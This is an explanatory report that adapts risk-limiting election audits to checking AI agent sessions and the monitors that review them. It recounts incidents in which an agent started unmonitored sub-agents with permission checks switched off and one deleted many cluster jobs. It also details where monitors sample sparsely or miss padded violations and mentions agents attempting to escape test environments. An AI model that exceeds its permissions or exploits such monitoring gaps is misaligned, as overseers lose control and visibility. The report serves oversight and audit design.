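Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed two cases in which the company's records failed. In one, an employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The monitors did not cover those agents either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster.

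The company found out about the agents because jobs had disappeared from the cluster, but the missing jobs could not show what the agent that deleted them had been trying to do. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The commentary describes the employee's AI use as unlogged, while Mowshowitz describes it only as unmonitored.

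Comparing the list of monitored sessions with the cluster's activity or the model's metered use might have revealed the gap before anything went wrong. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

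The other failure lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, but during this period they did not work on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes the failure to a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of any flags. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

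Anyone who looked for flags from those platforms would have found none, just as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. The company's first risk report, in February 2026, also did not include the platforms among the places where harm could arise.

This time, Anthropic still had the conversations. It ran a Claude model over every message people sent in the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to mark, but the company could repeat the check with a better model. Election officials who use a strongly software-independent system can reconstruct the result from the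 original record. Anthropic could do the same for the missing flags, but not for the deleted jobs.

Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. A compliance audit for agents could look for them before anyone draws a sample. The auditor would compare the log with at least one outside list, check the log's fingerprints and find out whether recording was on throughout the period on every platform. People may misunderstand what a setting does, so reading the settings isn't enough. Staff could also regularly test each platform, including those that contractors use, by sending a harmless request that should trigger a flag and checking whether the flag arrives. One such test would probably have exposed the contractor problem within days. As with parallel testing of voting machines, a successful test shows only that the system handled that request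 correctly.

The auditor needs direct access to the records for this work. When METR reviewed part of the August report, it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A reviewer in that position can judge whether the company's argument is sound, but cannot discover a platform the company forgot to include.

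## Drawing a random sample and deciding when to stop

Even with a complete record, an auditor has to choose which ballots or sessions people will read and decide when they have read enough. In a risk-limiting audit, officials publish the rules for both decisions beforehand, so nobody with a stake in the result can steer the sample or end the count when it suits them.

### The steps of an audit

For paper ballots, officials proceed in this order:

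1. They publish the reported results, complete the manifest, and fix the risk limit and the statistical test.
2. At a public meeting, they roll dice to produce a long random number, the seed.
3. A program uses the seed to pick ballots from the manifest.
4. People fetch those ballots and read the votes.
5. The auditors update a score that measures the evidence for the reported winner.
6. If the score has reached a level that depends on the risk limit, they stop and confirm the winner. If not, they draw more ballots. When the score never gets there, they end up counting every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result if the two disagree.

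Officials can also stop sampling at any point and count every ballot. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that this cannot raise the risk, because a full count always finds the right winner.

Many election audits have no rule for when to check more ballots. In 2009, Hall and colleagues found that state laws most commonly required officials to check a fixed share of the ballots, such as those from 1% of precincts in California, and then stop. Nobody can say how likely such an audit is to confirm the wrong winner. A company that reads a fixed share of its agents' sessions each week has the same problem, unless it has decided what would make it read more.

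The seed makes the draw both unpredictable and repeatable. For its 2025 audit, Colorado rolled the seed 54023377576816319259. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) lists it and links to the selection software's open code. One common way to use a seed is to add a counter to the end and apply a hash function, the same kind of function that protects a log against later changes. Hashing the seed followed by "1" produces a huge number, and the remainder after dividing that number by the number of ballots points to one line of the manifest. The seed followed by "2" gives the next ballot, and so on. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can repeat the calculation and check that officials fetched the right ballots.

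### Why the dice come after the results

In the earlier election with 10,000 ballots and a 5% margin, 250 misread ballots could have changed the winner. With a 10% risk limit, auditors who compare ballots with the scanner's readings would draw 96 ballots. A cheater who knew which 96 they would draw could alter the scanner's readings of 250 others, and the auditors would confirm the wrong winner every time. If the cheater doesn't know, each drawn ballot has a 2.5% chance of being one of the 250, so the chance that all 96 miss them is about 9%.

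The seed is the only thing a cheater must not know beforehand, and nobody knows it until the dice are rolled. The cheater may know everything else, including the risk limit, the software and the number of ballots the auditors plan to draw.

The results have to be final before the draw for a similar reason. Jamroga and colleagues write that in a comparison audit the voting system must first commit to its reading of every ballot. Otherwise someone could wait for the draw and then correct the readings of just the 96 ballots drawn. The manifest must be final too, or someone could rearrange it so that the altered ballots fell on lines the program hadn't picked.

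Officials roll the dice in public because someone who picked the seed in private could rig the sample. In this example, a dishonest official would need to try about eleven seeds, on average, to find one whose sample missed all 250 altered ballots. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, list access to uncompromised randomness among the method's critical assumptions. In November 2026, Georgia even picked the dice rollers at random from among state employees, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

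A company can put its agents' sessions through the same steps. At the end of October, it closes the list of sessions, gives an outside auditor the latest fingerprint of the log, and states the claim. The auditor rolls the dice only after these steps. No agent can find out during a session whether people will read it, because nobody has decided yet. Once the sample is drawn, nobody can change the log unnoticed, because the auditor already has its fingerprint. If the company instead marked sessions for review as they began, an agent that found the mark could behave well only in those sessions.

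### Turning any contest into an average

Elections have many rules for winning, and early audit methods needed separate mathematics for several of them. Stark (2020) reduced most of these rules to a single question in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, and the approach is known by the title's initials, SHANGRLA.

Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob. Each ballot gets the value 1 if it has a vote for Alice and not Bob, 0 if it has a vote for Bob and not Alice, and ½ if it has votes for both or neither. Alice won if and only if the average over all ballots is above ½. If she had 4,000 votes and Bob had 3,500 out of 10,000 ballots, the average would be 0.525. Stark calls the rule that assigns these values an assorter, and the statement that their average is above ½ an assertion.

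Other contests need more assertions or different values. With several candidates, the auditors need one assertion for each pair of a winner and a loser, or 15 when voters elect three of eight candidates. If Alice needs two-thirds of the valid votes, a vote for her is worth ¾, a vote for an opponent 0 and a blank ballot ½. Auditors can also break a ranked-choice election into comparisons of this kind, but they then have to confirm more than the result requires, so the audit may take more work than necessary.

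The auditors test all the assertions on the same ballots and confirm the result only when every one has passed. They can test each assertion at the full risk limit, because if the result is wrong, at least one assertion is false, and the chance that all of them pass can't be greater than the chance that a false one passes.

The claim that fewer than 1% of agent sessions contain a violation fits the scheme too. It works like an election in which the clean sessions need more than 99% of the vote to win. Each clean session scores 1/1.98, or about 0.505, and each violating session scores 0. A company with five rules could test five assertions, one for each rule, on the same sample and confirm that all five hold. But if it announced each rule separately as it passed, the chance of at least one false announcement could be well above the risk limit.

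### A bet against the loser

To test an assertion, auditors assume it is false and bet against that assumption. The score is the money an imaginary gambler would have, starting from 1. Before each ballot, the auditors choose a stake, λ, using only what they learned from earlier ballots. They then read the ballot and multiply the score by 1 + λ(*x* − ½), where *x* is the ballot's value. With λ = 0.4, a vote for Alice multiplies the score by 1.2, a vote for Bob multiplies it by 0.8, and a blank ballot leaves it unchanged. After two votes for Alice and one for Bob, the score is 1.152. The stake can't be more than 2, or a vote for Bob could push the score below zero.

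If Alice did not win, *x* averages ½ or less and the gambler has no advantage, whatever the stakes. A gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20, a case of Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching 20 and end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible without an advantage. Auditors with a 5% risk limit can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20, and those with a 10% limit can stop when it reaches 10.

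The size of the stake doesn't affect the risk, but it does affect how many ballots people have to read. In a method called BRAVO, the auditors set the stake from the reported vote shares. If Alice reportedly has 60% of the votes, λ is 0.4, and the audit takes about 150 ballots on average if the report is accurate. But if she actually won with only 52%, the votes for Bob reduce the score slightly faster than the votes for Alice increase it, so the auditors will often have to count every ballot to confirm that she won.

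Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) avoids this by having the auditors re-estimate Alice's share after each ballot, using all the ballots read so far, and set the next stake from the new estimate. When her lead turns out to be smaller than reported, the stakes shrink, and the auditors can still expect to confirm her win after a few thousand ballots. Unlike BRAVO, ALPHA also works when officials set each ballot aside after reading it. As the pile shrinks, the auditors replace the ½ in the formula with the average that the remaining ballots would have if the whole contest were tied.

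This version of the test uses only the paper ballots. Comparing each sampled ballot with the scanner's reading of it usually takes far fewer ballots, and auditors can use the same test for this comparison with different values of *x*.

### Why an ordinary p-value doesn't survive repeated looks

The more familiar way to weigh a sample is the p-value, the chance of getting evidence at least this favourable to a claim if the claim were false. It is valid when the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. If the auditor instead checks the p-value, enlarges the sample, and checks again, each check adds another chance of accepting a false claim.

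Suppose that exactly 1% of a very large number of sessions contain a violation, so the claim "fewer than 1%" is false. An auditor reads 299 random sessions and confirms the claim if all are clean, which happens 5.0% of the time. Otherwise, the auditor extends the sample to 473 sessions and allows up to one violation. If that test fails too, the auditor extends the sample to 628 and allows up to two. Each test used alone would confirm the false claim about 5% of the time, but together they confirm it 9.3% of the time. An auditor who could keep extending the sample forever would be certain to confirm it eventually.

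An ordinary test limits the chance of error at each sample size taken separately, while a sequential test limits the chance of an error at any point in the audit (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021, *RiLACS*). The betting test is sequential because Ville's inequality applies to the highest score the gambler ever reaches. The auditor can therefore check the score after every ballot, stop when it is high enough, or keep reading ballots for extra assurance, and the risk limit still holds.

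The same paper turns the test into a running estimate. After each draw, the auditor lists every average that the score has not ruled out, and with 95% confidence the true average is on the list at every stage. This would suit agents well, because the auditor could publish an upper limit on the violation rate and tighten it as people read more sessions. With λ = 0.5, the limit would drop to 1% after 601 clean sessions and to 0.2% after 3,000.

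### An audit of October's sessions

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1% of October's sessions contained a violation, and the auditor sets a 5% risk limit. The auditor starts by assuming that at least 1% did. In the simplest version, *x* is 1 for a session with a violation and 0 for a clean one. Because a low average now favours the claim, the auditor multiplies the score by 1 + λ(0.01 − *x*) after checking each session and stops when the score reaches 20.

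With λ = 0.5, each clean session multiplies the score by 1.005, so the score passes 20 after 601 clean sessions in a row. A violation multiplies the score by 0.505. The auditor needs 137 more clean sessions to make up the loss, so one violation lengthens the audit by 138 sessions, counting the violating session. At fifteen minutes each, 601 sessions would take one person about four weeks.

An auditor who bets more can finish sooner. The largest stake that can't make the score negative is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and with that stake the score reaches 20 after 299 clean sessions. A fixed-size sample needs the same number, because the score after a clean run is now exactly 1 divided by the chance of such a run when 1% of sessions contain violations. But a single violation multiplies the score by zero, so the auditor can't confirm the claim however many clean sessions follow.

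The table compares three stakes, assuming that the auditor keeps the same one throughout and can draw as many sessions as necessary.

| Stake (λ) | Sessions needed if all are clean | Sessions each violation adds | If the true rate is 0.1% | If the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 601 | 138 | Confirms after about 700 on average | Confirms after about 1,940 on average |
| 0.9 | 335 | 248 | Confirms after about 445 on average | Confirms 54% of the time |
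| 1.01 | 299 | No recovery | Confirms 74% of the time | Confirms 22% of the time |

The claim is true in the last two columns, so each audit there that fails to confirm it is wasted. If the auditor expects a violation rate of *p*, the score grows fastest with a stake of (0.01 − *p*)/0.0099, which is about 0.5 for an expected rate of 0.5%. An auditor who doesn't know what rate to expect could start at 0.5 and adjust the stake as results come in, as in ALPHA.

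The guarantee holds only if the auditor chooses each stake before learning the verdict on that session and updates the score in the order of the draw. Reviewers can break the second condition without meaning to. Suppose ten people review sessions in parallel and put the long, confusing ones aside for later. Violations may well be more common among those. If the score reaches 20 and the auditor stops before those sessions are reviewed, the sample behind the score is no longer random. The auditor should therefore wait for each session's verdict before counting any session drawn after it.

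The auditor may run out of money before the score reaches 20, but the highest score it reached is still evidence. If the claim were false, the chance of the score ever reaching 8, for example, would be at most one in eight. An auditor whose score peaked at 8 can report this figure, 12.5%, along with the fact that the audit did not confirm the claim at the limit set in advance.

### Use in American elections

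Hall and colleagues ran the first four risk-limiting audits of live elections in three California counties in 2008. They concluded that the methods were then too complex for routine large-scale use. Colorado enacted its risk-limiting audit law in 2009 but did not carry out an audit under it until 2017, according to Mueller's *Colorado completes November 7 election audit*.

In each Colorado county, a Democrat and a Republican read the sampled ballots together and enter what they see into the audit software, which compares it with the machine's reading. If the discrepancies could affect who won, the state orders another round or a full recount, as Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) explains. CPR News (2022) reported that the comparison is blind and that officials from 63 counties found no mismatches in that year's statewide races. In nine years of audits,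 the state has never found a discrepancy caused by faulty voting equipment, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). This record is good evidence that officials can run these audits routinely, but it doesn't measure how often the audits would catch a wrong winner, so the argument that they would do so depends on the mathematics.

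Georgia's officials planned to audit a sample of the ballots in the 2020 presidential election, but the contest was so close that they counted all of the roughly 5 million ballots by hand instead. Joe Biden still won, by 12,284 votes, over 1,000 fewer than in the first count. At that margin, an audit that used only the paper ballots, with a 5% risk limit, would have needed around a million of them on average, so sampling would have saved less work than usual.

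Four states (Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia) required risk-limiting audits by 2020, according to Stark, and California and Washington law authorised them. WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Georgia expanded its programme from two contests to 20 for the November 2026 midterms. The auditors counted 1,050,204 ballots in 600 randomly chosen batches, again with a 5% risk limit. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported that they confirmed all the results.

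Georgia's sample of a million ballots is so large in large part because the state draws whole batches. People counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in the state's 2022 audit. Stark calculated in a later paper that a method based on single cards would have needed about 1,300. A company that reviewed all the sessions of a few randomly chosen customers would waste effort in the same way.

Colorado's 2026 audit covered an election with nearly 2.74 million ballots (Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*). Republican representatives in six counties still refused to sign the results, which were certified because only a majority of each county's board has to sign. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the party in Boulder County objected that the audit covered only races with wide margins,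 and that the board could not check the chain of custody or the software. One of its members said he was not claiming any evidence of wrongdoing.

The objection about margins has some merit, whatever the motive behind it. Colorado's officials select the contests that each audit targets, and the risk limit applies only to those. The compliance audit has to check custody, because a random sample of ballots can't. A company that audited its agents would face the same complaint if it chose which rules to test, and it could reduce suspicion by letting an outsider choose them.

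### Hiring algorithms and the four-fifths rule

A Princeton senior thesis, *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), applies the method to software that screens job applicants. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects applicants from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A tool that selected 50% of men and 38% of women would fail this test, because 38 is 76% of 50.

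The rule can be written as an average above ½, just as an election can. Draw one woman and one man at random from the applicants. Score the pair 1.125 if the tool selected only the woman, 0.625 if it selected both, 0.5 if it selected neither and 0 if it selected only the man. The average over all such pairs is above ½ exactly when the women's rate is more than four-fifths of the men's. (This is one way to set up the test, and the thesis may do it differently.)

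The thesis presents one algorithm for comparing two groups and another for several. In both, the auditor presumes that the tool is unfair, keeps requesting data, and stops early if the evidence shows that it is fair. The tests used real employment data companies collected for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits caught every violation. With several groups, they sampled 66% of the data on average before confirming that a tool was fair.

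That is a modest reduction compared with Colorado's, where a few hundred ballots can be enough to settle a contest with millions. The likely reasons are smaller datasets, several comparisons that must all pass, and some groups whose rates were close to the threshold. An auditor who can't clear a tool goes on to read all the data and then knows the answer, which also makes the perfect detection rate less surprising. Still, the thesis shows that the method works on an AI system's decisions when the record already contains the answer. The data showed whether each applicant had been selected, whereas reviewers of agent sessions have to judge every session themselves.

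### Finished sessions and actions that nobody can undo

The random draw carries over to AI agents almost unchanged, provided the sessions are finished and the log is sealed. Because all the randomness comes from the dice, the auditor doesn't have to assume that violations are independent or spread evenly over the month. The 5% limit holds even if they all happened on one afternoon, or if an agent planned them with full knowledge of the audit method. An auditor who instead read the first 601 sessions of October would not have this guarantee.

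An agent audit cannot fall back on a full hand count the way an election audit can. The reported winner of an election usually takes office weeks after the vote, so officials have time to replace a wrong result before it does any damage. An agent's actions take effect at once. If people read all 50 million of a week's sessions, they would know the exact number of violations, but any deleted files would still be gone and any leaked passwords would still be public. Reading that many sessions is also impractical, so an audit of a large fleet may end without confirming the claim. The risk limit then covers only the chance of confirming a false claim and does not guarantee that errors will be corrected.

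Some agent output can wait, however. A company can hold back code changes, outgoing payments or letters to customers until an audit has finished, much as officials hold back certification. Suppose agents have prepared 1,000 code changes, each in its own session, and the claim is that fewer than 10 sessions contain a violation. Because the batch is small and reviewers never draw the same session twice, 258 clean reviews are enough for a 5% risk limit. If the reviewers find too many violations, they can read all 1,000 sessions in about 250 hours and reject the bad changes before anyone uses them.

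## Using an AI monitor and checking its verdicts by hand

So far, this report has assumed that reviewers judge each session without a monitor's verdict. In practice, a company usually has that verdict long before a person opens the session. Election officials similarly have the scanner's results before they audit ballots by hand. They can read each sampled ballot without using the scanner's result, or they can compare it with the scanner's reading of that ballot, which requires a far smaller sample.

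### Why a comparison takes fewer ballots

Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10%, and the auditors set a 10% risk limit. If they rely only on the ballots they read, the best stake multiplies the score by 1.1 for each vote for Alice and by 0.9 for each vote for Bob. These changes mostly cancel out, so the score is only about 1.65 after 100 typical ballots, and it takes around 460 ballots to reach the required 10.

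In a comparison audit, the auditors record how many votes the scanner overstated Alice's lead by on each ballot. The overstatement is 0 if the scanner read the ballot correctly, 1 if it turned a blank ballot into a vote for Alice, and 2 if it turned a vote for Bob into a vote for Alice. It is negative if the mistake reduced her lead. Alice really won if and only if the overstatement averages less than the margin, here 0.1 votes per ballot. A correctly read vote for Bob now supports the result as much as a correctly read vote for Alice. Each correctly read ballot multiplies the score by about 1.05, so 48 in a row are enough.

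The difference is much larger in close contests. At a margin of *m*, the logarithm of the score grows by about *m*²/2 per ballot when auditors read ballots alone, and by about *m*/2 when they compare each ballot with the machine's record of it. Auditors therefore need about 4.6/*m*² ballots on average if they read ballots alone, and Lindeman and Stark's figure of 4.8/*m* if they compare.

| Margin | Ballots needed when read alone | Ballots needed when compared with the scanner's readings |
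|---|---|---|
| 10% | 460 | 48 |
| 1% | 46,000 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 million | 4,800 |

Georgia's margin in the 2020 presidential election was about 0.25%. With a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit could have confirmed the result by checking about 2,500 ballots instead of a million, if every ballot checked had matched the machine's reading of it. Officials would have needed a saved reading of every ballot and a way to find the paper ballot for each reading.

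### Comparing the monitor with a human reviewer

For AI agents, an auditor can treat the monitor's verdict as the scanner's reading and a human's judgement of the same session as the ballot. This saves a lot of work when violations are common and the monitor catches most of them. Suppose a company claims that agents skipped a required test in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the true figure is 4%. With a 5% risk limit, an auditor who ignores the monitor must review about 2,700 sessions on average, because each violation lowers the score. If the monitor flagged exactly those 4%, the auditor can count every flagged session as a violation without opening it. The auditor then only has to show that the monitor missed violations in fewer than 1% of all sessions, which takes about 290 reviews of cleared sessions if none of them turns up a violation.

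When violations are rare, the monitor barely reduces the number of sessions people have to review. An auditor needs about 3,000 clean sessions to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a violation, with or without a monitor, because violations rarely interrupt a run of clean sessions anyway. The monitor is still useful because the company can act on what it finds, and people can check the sessions it cleared to estimate how many violations it missed.

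The monitor's verdicts, like the scanners' results, must be final before anyone rolls the dice to choose the sample. Reviewers also shouldn't see the verdicts, because they may skim a session they know the monitor cleared. Colorado's bipartisan teams likewise read each ballot without knowing how the machine read it. The auditor can mix flagged and cleared sessions, which should also help reviewers stay alert. Otherwise they would read thousands of sessions with almost nothing to find.

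Here, a session should count as "cleared" if the whole system would not have sent it to a person, because later filters discard some of the sessions that the monitor flags. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two incidents in which a Claude model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither flag reached a reviewer, probably because the later filters focus on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

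Human reviewers make mistakes too. In August, Anthropic reported that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks a model learns from. Some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What 3,000 reviews can show

Suppose a monitor clears 1,000,000 sessions and people re-read 3,000 of them, chosen at random. If they find no misses, the earlier rule of thumb gives an upper limit of three in 3,000 for the miss rate, so they can say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed at most about 1,000 violations.

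If they find one miss, the natural estimate is one in 3,000, or about 333 in total. The upper limit rises to about 1,580, because with that many misses the chance of finding at most one would be 5%. If they find two, the limit is about 2,100. These figures assume the auditor settled on 3,000 reviews beforehand. An auditor who might stop early should use the betting test.

At fifteen minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 750 hours. The people who review sessions at Anthropic read about fifty a week, so they would need more than a year.

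Whether 1,000 possible misses is a lot depends on how many violations the monitor caught. Suppose it flagged another 2,000 sessions and people confirmed violations in 1,000 of them. Even if reviewers found no violations in the sample, the monitor may have caught only half of all violations. If it actually caught at least 90%, the auditor could prove this only by showing that it missed no more than 111. That takes about 27,000 clean reviews, or more than three years of one person's work.

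If reviewers recognise only 80% of the violations they read, a clean sample is consistent with up to about 1,250 misses instead of 1,000. The auditor can estimate that percentage by adding sessions with known violations to the reviewers' sample without telling them.

When reviewers find a miss, the company should search for similar sessions. But the auditor must leave any misses found this way out of the estimate, because those sessions were not chosen at random.

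### Reading every high-consequence action

The 1,000 violations that a clean sample does not rule out could be rude emails or deleted databases. A company can reduce the most serious risk by having people read every session that includes an action that could do serious harm, and a sample of the rest. Suppose 2,000 of the million cleared sessions include an action such as deleting stored data, sending money or changing who has access to a system. With the same 3,000 reviews, people could read all 2,000 and a random 1,000 of the others.

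If the reviewers find no violations, they will have read every high-consequence session, and the monitor missed at most about 3,000 violations among the ordinary ones. A simple random sample of 3,000 sessions would lower the overall limit to about 1,000 missed violations, but it would include only about six high-consequence sessions. The company accepts more uncertainty about minor violations so that people can check all the serious actions.

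The company has to identify the 2,000 sessions without relying on the monitor, or the monitor's mistakes will carry over into the list. Searching the tool calls for dangerous commands will miss a deletion hidden in a script, so a database's record of deletions is better evidence. Without one, the company can list every session in which the agent had permission to delete anything, although that list may be too long to read in full.

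### How AI predictions can steer an audit

An auditor can draw each session with a probability that depends on how risky it seems, instead of dividing sessions into two groups. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how AI predictions can guide this draw without losing the statistical guarantee.

They consider an auditor who checks a company's recorded transactions. A sale recorded at $1,000 that really brought in $900 has a misstated fraction of 10%. The auditor wants to know what share of all the recorded money is wrong:

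*m** = Σ *πᵢfᵢ*

*πᵢ* is a transaction's share of the total recorded value and *fᵢ* is its misstated fraction. The audit must produce a range for *m** that is no wider than a chosen width and has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value. This audit estimates an amount, whereas an election audit checks whether the announced winner won.

An AI system reads the receipts and predicts how wrong each transaction is. It may have worked well at other companies, but nobody knows how accurate it will be at this one. The auditor draws a transaction with a probability proportional to its value multiplied by the AI's score, and checks it by hand. To correct for the uneven draw, the auditor divides the error by that probability, so an error in a transaction that was ten times as likely to come up counts a tenth as much. The expected result is then the same whatever the AI predicted.

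The auditor then uses the betting test to keep a running estimate of *m**, as in an election audit. Bad predictions can lengthen the audit but can't invalidate it, as long as every transaction that could contain an error has some chance of being selected. Shekhar and colleagues also give a version that measures during the audit how well the predictions match the auditor's findings, and doesn't rely on the predictions if they match poorly. In simulations, their weighted draws worked noticeably better than drawing every transaction with equal probability.

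The method is well suited to financial accounts because the recorded value limits the possible error. Shekhar and colleagues assume that a $10 sale cannot be wrong by more than $10, so the auditor can safely pay little attention to small sales. A low suspicion score from a monitor sets no such limit on the harm an agent may have done.

Suppose a monitor missed 100 violations among a million cleared sessions, and 90 of them are among 10,000 sessions with slightly raised scores. A sample of 3,000 drawn evenly from all the cleared sessions has only a 26% chance of including any of the 100. If reviewers instead draw 1,500 sessions from the 10,000 with raised scores and 1,500 from the other 990,000, they will find about 13 violations in the first group and probably none in the second. But a clean sample of 1,500 would be consistent with almost 2,000 misses in the second group, while a clean sample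 of 3,000 drawn evenly from all the cleared sessions would be consistent with only 1,000 in total.

Weighting by suspicion therefore helps the auditor find violations, but it is a poor way to rule them out. To rule out serious harm, the auditor needs weights based on what each agent was able to do, such as the largest payment it could make.

### GateAudit and the choice of the best agent

*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) uses risk-limiting audits to find which of several AI agents passes the most tasks in a test suite. Running every agent on every task takes a lot of computation, because a single run may take dozens of steps. GateAudit therefore first limits each run to, for example, 40 steps. If the agent finishes within the limit, its result is final, since a higher limit would not have changed it. Unfinished runs count as failures for now.

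These provisional results serve as the scanner's count and determine a provisional winner. The software then draws unfinished runs at random and runs them to the end. It keeps a betting score against each rival and stops when it has confirmed a winner at a 5% risk limit. If the provisional winner proves weaker than it looked, the software can switch to another candidate.

Panda tested the method on past runs of 40 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and on the programming problems in EvalPlus. The method avoided 54% to 87% of the full runs or continuations, with a limit of 40 steps for SWE-bench. Across limits from 10 to 40 steps, the saving ranged from 6.6% to 83.6%. In a live test, total running time fell by 19.8%.

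Much of this saving depends on assuming that a run that finished early would have ended the same way in the full evaluation. GateAudit can check this by re-running 150 of the settled results, chosen at random. When 2% of the settled results were wrong, the check found at least one error in 94.0% of trials, and the share of trials that ended with the wrong winner fell from 31.5% to zero.

If all 150 match, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 2%. Panda warns that a check that finds no errors does not by itself certify the winner. The auditor must either assume there are no errors or allow for as many as the check could have missed, and allowing for them makes a close contest much harder to settle.

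GateAudit audits evaluations, not live deployments, where its assumptions would be harder to meet. In a test suite, a program decides whether the agent passed, and the tester can rerun the task. A live session happens once, and a person has to judge whether the agent broke a rule.

Replacing a full check with a simpler one can change the results. In one live test, switching off a model's written reasoning changed the outcome in 11 of the 13 cases where two candidates had differed. A company that replaces its monitor with a faster one should compare both monitors' verdicts with human verdicts on the same sessions.

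### How much Anthropic's monitors read

People can compare their verdict with a monitor's only if the monitor read the session. Anthropic describes its monitoring of internal AI use in an appendix to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reproduces the sampling rates. One of the two monitors reads only the model's reply, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the preceding conversation.

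| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply only | All |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding-agent software | Conversation and reply | 25% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | Conversation and reply | 0.2% |
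| Everything else | Conversation and reply | 0.02%, not consistently |

Filters then reduce the flagged sessions to about 50 a week for human review. The rates in August were the same as in April, and the main difference was that Anthropic had moved the monitor with the fuller view to a newer model. Anthropic had explained in April that this monitor reads everything the reply-only monitor flags.

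The 25% applies to each tool call, so the chance that the monitor reads at least part of a session rises with the number of calls. If the draws are independent, a session with ten such calls has a 94% chance of at least one reading, while a session with a single call has a 25% chance. A later draw can still reveal an earlier violation, because the monitor also sees the preceding conversation. The monitor can catch misconduct in the last call only if that call is drawn.

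At a rate of 0.2%, even a session with 200 calls has only a 33% chance of any of its calls being read. According to the commentary, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in activity sampled at that rate.

Anthropic extended its monitoring at the end of August but gave no new sampling rates. It admitted that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. For its cybersecurity tests, it added an automated filter that checks each action as the agent attempts it. If the agent tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

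An auditor should treat a session that no monitor read as cleared, since nobody would have reviewed it. Otherwise a company could improve its monitor's apparent accuracy by having it read fewer sessions. (Sessions missing from the log need the separate treatment described earlier.)

### What planted test cases measure

Reviewers who sample at random will almost never draw a very rare violation, such as an agent sabotaging its company's research. Companies therefore create sessions that contain the misconduct, give them to the monitor and count how many it flags. This resembles testing a voting machine by casting known votes on it. The test measures the monitor's catch rate for the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to include.

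Anthropic published a range of such results in April. The monitor with the fuller view flagged all the artificial sessions in which a model behaved dangerously or schemed against its developers. It flagged five of seven real internal sessions that staff had selected because the model had been reckless or created a security risk. Seven cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that invented misconduct may be easier to recognise than real misconduct.

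The monitor also flagged fewer cases when harmless text surrounded them. It flagged 87% of one set of difficult test cases, 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, and 32% when Anthropic added another 200,000 tokens after it. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic, because in practice the monitor reads a long session several times as it develops.

A monitor's flag is useful only if a person then sees the session. Anthropic planted five sessions in one day's traffic, and the filters that run after the monitor let four of them through. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true share let through could be as low as 34%. The filters removed 95% of what the monitor flagged, so even a small change to them could affect which cases people see. Anthropic said it regularly adjusted the filters without measuring how many violations they then discarded.

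Planted cases give a misleading result if real violations look different. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted cases, and reviewers confirm 1,000 violations among the real sessions it flagged. The company might conclude that there were about 1,111 violations and that the monitor missed 111. But suppose 950 of the confirmed violations resemble the planted cases, while the other 50 are of an unfamiliar kind that the monitor catches only 5% of the time. It would have missed about 106 of the familiar kind and 950 of the unfamiliar kind, a total almost ten times the company's estimate. If the monitor cleared a million sessions, a random check of 3,000 of them would have a 96% chance of including at least one of these misses.

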